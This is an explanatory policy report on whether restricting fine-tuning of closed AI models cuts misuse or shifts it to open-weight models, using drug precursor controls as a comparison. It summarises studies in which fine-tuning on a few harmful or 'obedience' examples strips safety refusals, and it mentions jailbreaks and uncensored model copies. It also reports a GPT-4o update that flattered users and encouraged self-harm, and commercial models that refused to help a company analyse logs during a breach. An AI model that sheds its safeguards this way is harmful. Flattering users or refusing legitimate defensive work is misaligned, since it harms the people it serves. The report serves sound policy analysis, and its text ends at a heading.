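# Do restrictions on fine-tuning closed AI models reduce misuse or move it to open-weight models?

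## Fine-tuning, gated access and the question of displacement

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour or improve its abilities. A software company might use it to make a general language model answer in the style of its support desk, and a laboratory might use it to teach a model the vocabulary of a speciality. Criminals can also use it to make a model write malware that it would otherwise refuse to write. Companies that keep their models private can gate fine-tuning by screening customers and training data, refusing jobs that look harmful, or withdrawing the service. OpenAI is scheduled to finish withdrawing its service in January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. But other developers publish capable models that anyone can download and train. How much gating reduces misuse depends on how many of the people it turns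 away use those models instead, and on what they can do with them.

### Two ways to customise a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model writes in reply to a given text. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) points out that most open-weight models are not "open source" in the full sense, because their developers publish the weights without the training data or the training code.

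The difference between closed and open-weight models that matters for misuse is control. The developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall published weights. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* includes this contrast in its definitions.

Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning through an API. The customer prepares a file of example conversations, each ending in the reply the customer would like to get, and uploads it. The provider trains a private copy of the model on that file and gives the customer an address at which to use the result. The customer never receives the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the training step as

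$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change to them. Each of the *m* examples has standing instructions *s*, a user's message *u* and a desired reply *a*. Fine-tuning searches for the Δθ that makes the desired replies most probable. The formula is the same for harmless and dangerous replies, so a provider that wants to prevent harmful fine-tuning has to check the customer, the data or the finished model.

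These services limit what customers can do and see. According to Miller and colleagues, OpenAI's accepts a file of at most 512 megabytes and a handful of settings, and shows the customer only a few summary measures of how training went. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use any data and any training method, and no company reviews either. A small organisation can obtain the hardware, since most of the open models that Miller and colleagues examined can probably run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. Fine-tuning also takes fewer computing resources than it used to. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) cites a method that cut the number of weights to adjust in GPT-3, a large OpenAI model, by a factor of roughly 10,000 with little apparent loss of quality, and a later refinement that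 cut the memory needed for fine-tuning fifteenfold.

People without suitable machines can rent them. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, for example, offers to train open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into versions that the customer owns. Renting puts a company back in a position to refuse a job, which no one can do when the user owns the hardware.

Researchers who fine-tune models already usually choose open ones. Miller and colleagues found 258 papers that used open models in ways requiring the weights, and about two thirds of them involved fine-tuning. None of the papers they sampled on GPT-4 and Claude 3, two closed model families, fine-tuned those models. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-3 family.

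### What fine-tuning adds and what it removes

Fine-tuning can aid misuse by adding skill in a narrow field without the enormous expense of training a model from scratch. Miller and colleagues describe how researchers at Ohio State University assembled a chemistry dataset and fine-tuned several open models on it. One of those models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both far more general systems, on many chemistry tasks. The research was legitimate, but the same method would also work for someone with harmful aims and the right data. Chan and colleagues, using the example of a chemical attack by a small group, argue that cheaper fine-tuning lowers the cost of an attack by more than it helps the authorities prevent one, though they wrote in 2023 that the argument applied better to future models than to those available then.

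Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's API, and on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the developers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the most harmful grade.

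| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedience" examples with no harmful content (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

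The starting figures vary because the experiments used different standing instructions. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The "obedience" examples gave the model a new name and had it agree cheerfully to innocent requests, so a filter for dangerous content would have found nothing. The bottom two rows concern customers with no bad intentions, who wanted a more useful model and would have got a less safe one, probably without noticing.

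Both models in these experiments are long out of date, and providers have since changed their safeguards. The grades also measure compliance more than competence, and a model that complies with a request for malware may still write malware that does not work. The interpretation of the experiments in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), has lasted. Because the models complied with many kinds of request that had not appeared in the training examples, the brief concludes that fine-tuning had removed a general restraint and exposed the behaviour beneath it. It also argues that a closed model with a fine-tuning API carries much the same risk as an open one. Later work complicates the picture a little, since narrow training can have unexpected effects in other areas. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep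 finding new ways to fool AI* describes a model that learned to give insecure coding advice and then produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas.

How much a person loses by switching from a strong closed model to a weaker open-weight one depends partly on why they want to fine-tune. Someone who only wants to remove refusals is limited to what the underlying model already knows, so the weaker model is a poorer replacement. Someone who wants to add a narrow skill and has good training data may lose less, because the data supplies more of what the model lacks. The Ohio State case is some evidence of this, at least for chemistry questions on a test.

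### Where a refused user can go

Suppose a provider turns down a fine-tuning job that a customer intended for fraud. The customer has five courses open:

- Give up. The fraud does not happen, or happens without the help of a model.
- Prompt the closed model as it stands. The customer keeps the model's general ability but meets its refusals and the provider's monitoring, and has to find wording that gets past both.
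- Get the fine-tuning anyway, through a false company name, a stolen account or a reseller. The customer then has exactly what the provider tried to withhold, at some extra cost and some risk of detection.
- Try another closed provider with looser checks. A company still holds the weights, and it can still watch the account and close it.
- Use an open-weight model. On the customer's own machines, no provider sees the training data or the output.

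Critics of gating usually have only the move to open weights in mind, but all five forms of displacement count. Net risk reduction is the harm that a restriction prevents, minus the harm that moves elsewhere and any new harm the restriction causes. If, hypothetically, six of ten refused fraudsters give up and the other four switch to an open-weight model that serves them half as well, the restriction has removed 80 per cent of the harm. If all ten switch to a model that serves them equally well, it has removed none. Net risk reduction could even be negative, since a fraudster running a model on a private machine no longer risks a ban.

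Some people who want a model without refusals don't need to fine-tune one themselves, because others have already done the training. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A customer turned away by a closed-model provider can download one of these. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that users can also bypass an open model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or clever prompting, after which no one can recall the model.

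Counting open-weight misuse is therefore a poor way to measure displacement. A criminal who preferred an open-weight model from the start, for privacy or price, would have used it whether or not a closed provider offered fine-tuning. A surge in open-weight training after a provider closes its fine-tuning service doesn't show that misuse has moved either, because most of the people who switch may be ordinary customers. Chan and colleagues list legitimate uses such as adapting models to minority languages that a large developer would never serve and independent research on how the models work. If gating makes that work slower or more expensive without moving it elsewhere, the loss is a drawback of the policy even though it involves no misuse.

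### Precursor control as a comparison

For decades, governments have regulated the chemical trade to keep useful materials away from a minority of harmful users. Precursor control is the regulation of trade in the chemicals used to make illicit drugs. Strictly, a precursor is an ingredient that becomes part of the drug's molecule, as ephedrine does in methamphetamine. Regulators use the term "essential chemicals" for substances that are used in the process but don't end up in the product, such as the potassium permanganate used to make cocaine. In looser use, "precursor" covers both. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) sets out the reasoning that scarcer ingredients should reduce the supply of the drug, raise its price and lower consumption. Wholesale controls apply to firms that make, import and distribute chemicals in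 bulk. The US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act (1989), for example, required wholesalers to keep records of their sales of listed chemicals and let law enforcement examine them. Retail controls apply to shop sales, mostly of cold remedies containing pseudoephedrine, another starting material for methamphetamine. The US Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2006 limited how much a customer could buy, set storage conditions and required sellers to record buyers' details.

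Precursor control is a useful comparison because, like gating, it restricts a legitimate input to prevent a harmful product. Only a small portion of the chemicals, equipment and materials on offer goes to illicit manufacture, according to *Precursors* (2025), the annual precursor report of the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties. Most of the people a control affects are therefore innocent, and they can be left with a less effective product. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, a study from Western Australia, notes that phenylephrine, which replaced pseudoephedrine in various cold remedies, works less well on a blocked nose. Illicit drug makers can look for another chemical, supplier or country, much as a refused AI customer can look for another model. Because these controls took effect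 on known dates in markets where officials already recorded prices, purity, arrests and hospital admissions, researchers have been able to compare the years before and after. No comparable body of work exists yet for fine-tuning.

### Displacement, substitution, diversion and rebound

Displacement occurs when a restriction moves harmful activity to another place, method, supplier or tool. When patrols make burglary harder in one street, burglars may move to the next. In *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion*, the criminologist Guerette lists five forms (spatial, temporal, target, tactical and offence) and mentions a sixth, in which a new offender replaces the old one. In AI, switching to a rival provider resembles spatial displacement, and prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it is a change of tactics. People can also wait for open-weight models to catch up, which resembles temporal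 displacement. These models tend to match closed ones only after a delay, known as the capability lag.

Guerette also quotes a police officer who accepts that offenders will go elsewhere, saying "as long as it is outside of our jurisdiction, we don't care." An AI company could easily adopt the same attitude. If it counts only the misuse on its own service, it will record the same success whether a customer it refuses gives up or downloads another model.

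Restrictions can also reduce misconduct they don't target, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* gives the example of a project against commercial burglary that also reduces shoplifting. An identity check on fine-tuning customers might likewise deter someone who had planned only to prompt the model.

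Substitution is a form of displacement in which people replace a restricted thing with another that does the same job. For example, drug makers replace controlled precursors with "designer precursors", which INCB defines as close chemical relatives of a controlled precursor, made to get round the control and usually without any recognised legitimate use. Training an open-weight model because a closed one is out of reach is also substitution, although the open model has many legitimate uses.

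Diversion means getting hold of the restricted thing itself, by illicit resale, theft or false identity. The United Nations' *UN drug alert stops shipment* reports that authorities used an international system of pre-export notices to stop the diversion of three tons of a fentanyl precursor to illicit makers. Fine-tuning a closed model through a stolen business account is also diversion. A provider can reduce diversion by checking its customers more carefully, but no checks on its own service affect an open-weight model that someone else has published.

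Rebound is the return of a market or an activity towards its earlier level after a restriction has disrupted it. Suppose a government bans a solvent used to make a drug, and the drug's price doubles, then falls back within eighteen months as manufacturers find a new source. A researcher who stopped collecting data after six months would call the ban a success, and one who looked only at the second year might miss that it had ever worked. Misuse of AI models could follow the same course, dropping when a provider closes its fine-tuning service and climbing again when a better open-weight model comes out. The harm prevented in the meantime would still count, so it matters how long misuse stays down as well as how far it falls.

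## Three answers and the reasoning behind them

The public debate most relevant to fine-tuning restrictions is about whether governments should limit the release of open-weight models. Both questions depend on how much a closed model's safeguards help while open models are available. The reasoning supports three answers about fine-tuning restrictions: they mostly move misuse elsewhere, they reduce harm even though some misuse gets past them, or they delay misuse until open models catch up. Few participants in the debate write directly about fine-tuning services, so parts of each argument are extended from what they say about open-weight models. Several participants also accept parts of more than one answer.

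### Gating mostly moves misuse

This answer grew out of the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model or service adds beyond what is already available. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, traces the idea to a policy brief in which Bommasani, Kapoor and others asked readers to judge open models against closed models or older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned that advice into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then asks what risk open models add, how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and which assumptions the answer rests on. The 25 authors, from universities, civil society groups and companies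 including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete.

They also worked through two cases of their own. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, though that was in early 2024, when models were much weaker at hacking. They rated it as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Developers of closed image models could block such requests, but users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many prominent image models ran on a phone or a laptop. Tighter restrictions on closed image models could have done little to prevent these images, because people who wanted them already had a good substitute.

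In the debate about open releases, marginal risk is the risk that published weights add beyond that of the closed models people can already use. For gating, it is the risk that an unrestricted fine-tuning service would add beyond that of the open weights people can already download. If that added risk is small, closing the service prevents little misuse. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this comparison, since they say analysts can measure marginal risk against baselines other than the present situation.

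The idea reached US policy through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) was a report that a presidential order had required. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Powerful models with published weights pose more of it than powerful models without.
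- Powerful models with published weights pose more of it than other technologies, such as search engines, or smaller AI models do.
- Future releases would add it to whatever the weights already in circulation make possible.

The third condition matters most for gating because it assumes that policy can no longer undo the release of published weights. Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, GitHub and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security all supported a marginal-risk approach in their comments to the agency. Some drew firm conclusions from it, such as Databricks, a data company, which wanted open weights allowed even for the most advanced models. NTIA advised the government to monitor open models without mandating restrictions. It also cautioned, in a passage that advocates of openness quote less often, that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe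 one. On this view, a company could hardly defend selling unfiltered fine-tuning by pointing to the uncensored models on Hugging Face.

In 2026 the most prominent advocates of openness are companies that build open models or depend on them. In July, 32 companies and industry bodies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter to US policymakers. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and OpenAI among the signatories. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of them on release. But they deny that closed models are inherently safe, and warn that a few closed models could become single points of failure. OpenAI signed while withdrawing its fine-tuning service, so a company can oppose legal limits on open weights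 and still restrict access to its own models.

An analysis from a Washington think tank, Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, comes closer to an argument about displacement. It holds that closed models can give much of the same textual help with weapons as open ones, and that foreign open models will stay available whatever the United States does to its own developers. Applied to fine-tuning, the case runs as follows:

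1. Open-weight models are close to closed ones in ability and cheaper to run. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rivalled leading US models at roughly half the running cost.
2. Nobody can recall published weights, and one country's rules do not bind another country's developers.
3. A person whom a closed provider refuses can therefore switch to an open model and train away whatever safeguards it has.
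4. After the switch, the provider can no longer watch that person's activity or ban the account.
5. Lawful customers run into the same restrictions and lose time, money or the use of a better tool.
6. Gating therefore prevents little harm at a considerable cost. Effort does more good where misusers have no way round. For chemical and biological weapons, the Wilson Center points to laboratory access, materials, equipment and practical expertise.

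An incident in July 2026 illustrates the fifth step. An attacker using an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), the company asked commercial models to help analyse its logs, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. *When guardrails go wrong*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the switch also let Hugging Face run the analysis on its own machines without sending sensitive logs to anyone. The article still says models should refuse clearly criminal requests.

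The incident involved prompting, not fine-tuning, but it shows a refused user switching to an open-weight model and completing the task. That user was the victim of the crime. Businesses have reacted similarly to government restrictions. Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026) recounts that the US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. In July, PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported that limits on access to advanced US models were raising businesses' interest in open alternatives. Interest is weaker evidence than a count of customers who moved, and neither report concerns criminals.

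The argument's third step is its weakest. People who are refused may not switch to an open model even though they can, and the sources that establish how good open models are contain little evidence of how many do. Advocates reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict. GitHub told NTIA in 2024 that the available evidence on the marginal risk of open releases did not justify government restrictions, and Kapoor and colleagues found the research on most kinds of misuse too thin to establish a marginal risk. This reply has more force against a law that would bind everyone than against a company deciding what to sell, since the company pays for much of the restriction itself in lost business and may reasonably act on weaker evidence.

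Two of the reasons that advocates give are also in tension: that closed models' safeguards can be bypassed, and that restrictions push misusers to open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer, citing experiments by Qi and colleagues in which users could strip a closed model's safeguards through a fine-tuning API. But a person who can get harmful training past a closed provider has no need to switch to an open-weight model. Restrictions can therefore displace more misuse as they become more effective, which would make substitution matter more.

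### Gating reduces harm even when it leaks

Some researchers start from the people who might misuse a model and what it would cost them to do so. Chan and colleagues picture these people spread along a scale according to how much they would gain from an attack after subtracting its costs. Anyone above zero has a reason to go ahead. Cheaper fine-tuning pushes everyone up the scale, so more people end up above zero, even though each person's motives stay the same. A restriction should push them back down. In symbols, if *N*(*x*) is the number of people whose net gain exceeds *x*, and Δ is what the restriction costs each of them, then

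$$\text{people who give up} = N(0) - N(\Delta)$$

Suppose 100 people would profit from misusing a fine-tuned closed model, and switching to the next-best method would leave each of them worse off by the equivalent of $500 in effort, money and poorer results. If 40 of them stood to gain less than $500, those 40 would give up. The other 60 would switch but gain less. In these terms, the claim that gating merely moves misuse means that the loss from switching, Δ, is close to zero.

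Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, supply much of the rest of the case, by setting out what a closed provider can do that the publisher of an open model cannot. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar view of the difference. Although he denies ever having sought a ban on open models, he says that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to them or to monitor their use, as *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports. Their reasoning, together with that of Chan and colleagues, gives this argument:

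1. People who might misuse a model differ in skill, patience and how much they want the result.
2. A closed provider's fine-tuning service is the easiest way to customise a model. Chan and colleagues point out that the provider supplies the computers and the training code, so a beginner has only a few commands to learn.
3. A gate takes the easiest way from people the provider refuses. What remains is harder to use or works less well, so some of them stop.
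4. People who keep using the closed service do so where the provider can check who they are, watch for misuse and close their accounts.
5. When a safeguard fails, the provider can repair it for every user at once, or withdraw the model.
6. Harm therefore falls, unless nearly everyone who is refused moves to something equally good.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have fixed gpt-oss-120b this way, because that model is open-weight, with more than three million downloads a month, and existing copies would have kept working. Other closed models need repairs too, and their developers can patch them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on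 capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, wordings that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Safeguards on closed and open models can differ widely. The Next Web reports that in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. The result supports the view that a closed provider can withhold something of value. But someone who wanted to fine-tune a closed model only to stop it refusing could more easily switch to GLM-5.2, which had few refusals to remove.

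Critics make the same argument against the claim about unskilled users. According to the Centre for Future Generations, altering an open model takes little expertise or money, and a beginner can instead download an uncensored one or pay a hosted service to do the training. Closed providers are no longer the only ones offering the convenience that Chan and colleagues described in 2023.

Chan and colleagues offer the best answer to this. They agree that removing safeguards is extremely cheap, but are much less sure that adding a dangerous skill is. That requires suitable training data, which may be scarce, and some practical knowledge is never written down. An uncensored model is probably enough for a fraudster who needs fluent emails. Someone who hopes to make a chemical weapon needs much more, and a person able to assemble the training data is unlikely to be the kind of impatient beginner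 whom restrictions deter most easily.

Hardware requirements can also make it possible to supervise some of the people who switch to open models. The largest open models need more memory than most people own. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, has 320 billion weights according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and storing them at four bits each takes 160 gigabytes, several times what a consumer graphics card holds. Many users will therefore rent machines. Kapoor and colleagues note that dedicated hosting companies know which models they serve and could work with developers to monitor them. NTIA adds that large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand can reach them. Smaller models on private computers escape this supervision, so the benefit depends on whether a smaller model would be good enough for the user's purpose.

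Casper and colleagues want open models to have defences against harmful fine-tuning, but they write that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make such fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Gating should be judged by the same modest standard.

### Gating buys time

A third group accepts that open models will catch up and asks what defenders can do before then. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Defenders can use this time to find and fix weaknesses in computer networks with the strongest closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. AISI's concern became more pressing in April 2026, when two closed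 models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began.

AISI was writing about open models in general and not about fine-tuning services, but preparation time depends on those services as well. The gap protects defenders only if attackers cannot use the closed model in the meantime. If a provider let anyone train the refusals out of its best model, attackers could have that model's full abilities from the day the service opened, however far behind the open models were. The argument for gating is then:

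1. Closed models usually reach a dangerous level of ability first.
2. Open models reach it later, by four to seven months in AISI's hacking tests.
3. If the closed provider's gates hold, attackers have to wait while defenders work with the stronger model.
4. When an open model catches up, the gate stops protecting that level of ability.
5. The lasting value of the gate therefore depends on what defenders accomplished in the interval, and on whether anyone lengthened it by delaying or limiting open releases.

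Each time a closed developer makes another advance, attackers have to wait again for open-weight models to catch up. Fine-tuning restrictions that work can keep attackers a few months behind indefinitely, which is worth more than a single delay. But defenders still have only those months to deal with each new ability.

Chan and colleagues made an earlier and more hopeful version of the argument in 2023. They were answering the objection that restrictions on models are pointless because better training methods will eventually put every ability within everyone's reach. Suppose that an advanced model costs $100 million to train and that the cost halves every nine months. The time *t*, in months, until the cost falls to $1,000 comes from

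$$10^8 \times 0.5^{t/9} = 10^3$$

The calculation gives a delay of about 150 months, or more than twelve years. The paper says a delay this long could be extremely useful, and suggests developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, or strengthening liability law. But the calculation applies to someone who has to train a model from scratch. If any developer pays to train one and publishes the weights, the wait ends that day for everyone else. Gating can exploit only the delay that AISI measured in months, which is far too short to develop antiviral drugs.

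In 2026, The Next Web reported a disagreement over how much defenders can do in a few months. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Open models would then favour defence, since anyone could adopt a successful protection. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, saying that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. He concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

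Each description fits some cases. A software company can patch a flaw once and send the repair to millions of machines, which is the kind of defence Delangue had in mind. A hospital with old equipment may be unable to install the repair for months. Time helps most when one organisation can make the fix for everyone, and a few months may achieve little when thousands of organisations must each act.

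The Hugging Face break-in poses a harder problem for this argument, because it suggests that gates meant to give defenders time can instead delay them. The closed models refused to help a defender during the incident, while an open model agreed to help. The signatories of the July letter conclude more generally that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. An industry alliance whose founders included Adobe, CrowdStrike and Siemens also argued in July 2026 that denying defenders capable open systems was the wrong response. Its statement, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, called for openness paired with strong safeguards and rules against malicious use.

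AISI's idea already assumes that defenders have access to the best closed systems, so the refusals are more a problem with how providers treated one defender than with preparation time itself. A provider could identify defenders and give them fewer restrictions, but this would be another form of gating, and it would work only if the checks were quick enough for a company under attack. Amodei rejects the premise that wider access automatically puts defenders ahead of attackers, according to 李 (2026) in *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试*.

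People who think gating buys time also have to say how open releases should be handled, since those determine how long the delay lasts. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and measures against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities cheaply. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", so he objects only to some open releases. Casper and colleagues propose staged deployment, in which a developer offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* combines tiered release with investment in safeguards and in society's ability to cope. NTIA's 2024 report recommended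 that the government track the lag between closed and open models and keep the option of restricting access, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

At least one open developer has delayed a release for this reason. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August 2026 because of the cybersecurity risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs if their maintainers wanted it. The offer uses the delay to help those projects prepare.

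Critics see commercial motives in the demand for limits on open releases. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, noted that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. The headline of his article, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), goes on to accuse the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Amodei answers that the tests he proposes would also apply to closed models, including Anthropic's. But the same tests may still burden open developers more, because they cannot repair a model that fails after release, as closed developers can. No such tests govern open releases now. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of some closed models for hacking risk, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open ones. This is a practical problem for gating, because how long a company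 can delay misuse by restricting its own fine-tuning depends on what its competitors release.

### Four questions of fact

Part of this dispute is about values, such as how to weigh a customer's privacy against a provider's ability to catch a criminal. Much of the rest depends on four questions that evidence could answer.

| Question | Gating mostly moves misuse | Gating reduces harm even when it leaks | Gating buys time |
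|---|---|---|---|
| Does restricting an input work when substitutes exist? | Hardly, because users replace it | Partly, because replacing it costs something | Yes, until suppliers adapt |
| Do the gates hold? | Often not, and lawful users pay anyway | Well enough to stop beginners and catch some others | They have to, for as long as open models lag |
| How close are the substitutes? | Close enough for most misuse | Worse or harder to use | Behind now, level within months |
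| Who switches? | Most people who are refused | Mainly the skilled and determined | More people as open models improve |

The long record of drug precursor controls offers better evidence than recent AI restrictions do about the general question of whether restricting an input works when people can replace it.

The strength of the restrictions affects how to interpret all the other evidence. Suppose a provider announces strict screening and researchers then see no rise in the misuse of open models. The screening may have persuaded people to give up, or it may equally have stopped nobody, so that nobody had to switch to an open model. Researchers can tell these apart only by testing the screening itself, for instance by submitting harmful training data and recording how much gets through.

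How well an open model can replace a closed one depends on the type of misuse, so a single figure for the gap between them isn't enough. An open model that trails by six months may be good enough for fraud but not for breaking into a well-defended network. The models have to be compared after fine-tuning, on the task the refused person had in mind.

Who switches may be the hardest of the four to find out, since people with criminal aims don't explain their choice of software. The clearest cases of switching involve lawful users, who talk about it openly. Hugging Face had skilled engineers, its own machines and an emergency, all of which a would-be fraudster may lack. If those who give up are mostly beginners and those who switch are mostly experts, a restriction could stop most of the people it blocks and still leave most of the serious harm in place.

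## What precursor controls did to drug markets, and for how long

Some precursor controls have sharply cut the supply of a drug, but most of the markets they disrupted later recovered at least partly. In the widest review of the evidence, Giommoni and colleagues (2025) judged 14 of 37 interventions effective and 23 ineffective. Most were laws. Two were closures of companies that had supplied illicit drug makers, and some of the largest falls on record followed those closures.

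### How the review chose and judged its studies

Giommoni and colleagues included only quantitative studies of a drug's supply, use or harms. Each study also needed a design that could separate the effect of a control from other changes: a randomised trial, a comparison with a place that had no such control, or a series of measurements with at least three points before the control and three after. Twenty-six studies qualified, from 11,289 search results and the suggestions of other experts. None was a randomised trial. Twenty of the studies come from the United States, and 23 cover methamphetamine, three cover cocaine and one covers heroin. The most recent intervention dates from 2010.

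| Kind of intervention | Number studied | Judged effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale controls | 10 | 5 |
| Retail controls | 25 | 7 |
| Closures of companies diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |

The count of 14 out of 37 depends on which outcomes are used to judge each control, so it should not be read as the chance that a new control will work. Some retail laws count as effective because police found fewer small drug laboratories, even where the price of the drug did not change. A 1992 US rule on solvents counts as ineffective because cocaine's price and purity stayed the same, although seizures fell by 29 per cent. Giommoni and colleagues did not average the effects because the studies measured different outcomes over different periods and in markets at different stages of growth. A 2011 review of methamphetamine controls in North America found reductions after a similar share of interventions,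 seven of 15.

### How a time series isolates an effect

Of the 26 studies, 24 are interrupted time series. Researchers take a regular measurement, such as monthly hospital admissions for methamphetamine, and use its pattern before a control took effect to predict what would have happened without the control. The estimated effect is the difference between that prediction and what actually happened.

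Comparing average admissions before and after a law can mislead if admissions were already rising. Suppose they rise by 10 a month for a year, from 390 to 500, and a new law then holds them at 445. The average is 445 in both years, so the law appears to have had no effect. But if the rise had continued, admissions would have averaged 565 in the second year, so the law prevented about 120 a month.

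James Cunningham and his team used a more careful version of this method in twelve studies of North American controls, which the review's lead author examines in a separate critique, Giommoni (2024), *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*. In simplified form, the model is

$$y_t = \omega I_t + N_t$$

Here *y* is the measurement in month *t*, and *I* is 0 before the control and 1 after it. *N* covers everything that would have happened without the control, including the trend, seasonal changes, the influence of one month on the next, and chance. The number ω is the shift the researchers attribute to the control.

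The model cannot separate a control's effect from the effects of other events in the same month, so most of the studies also track drugs that the control should not affect. After a US law of August 1995 tightened the rules on methamphetamine ingredients, methamphetamine arrests in California fell by 51 per cent, while arrests for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change. If the police had been making fewer drug arrests overall, all four figures should have dropped. The 1989 law restricted ingredients for heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine, so the useful comparison for that law was marijuana, whose price did not rise with the others.

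Comparisons with other drugs cannot rule out the influence of an event that affected only the drug being studied. For example, if a police campaign against methamphetamine laboratories began in the same month as a law, its effects could not be separated from the law's. Giommoni and colleagues rated most of the time series as having a low risk of bias, but for seven studies they saw a high risk that outside events had influenced the results. Two studies reduced this problem by comparing US states that restricted cold remedies at different times, since a national event would have affected all the states at once. No study looked closely at enforcement, so when a law failed, the research cannot establish whether the rule was poor or officials hardly applied it.

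### The largest effects

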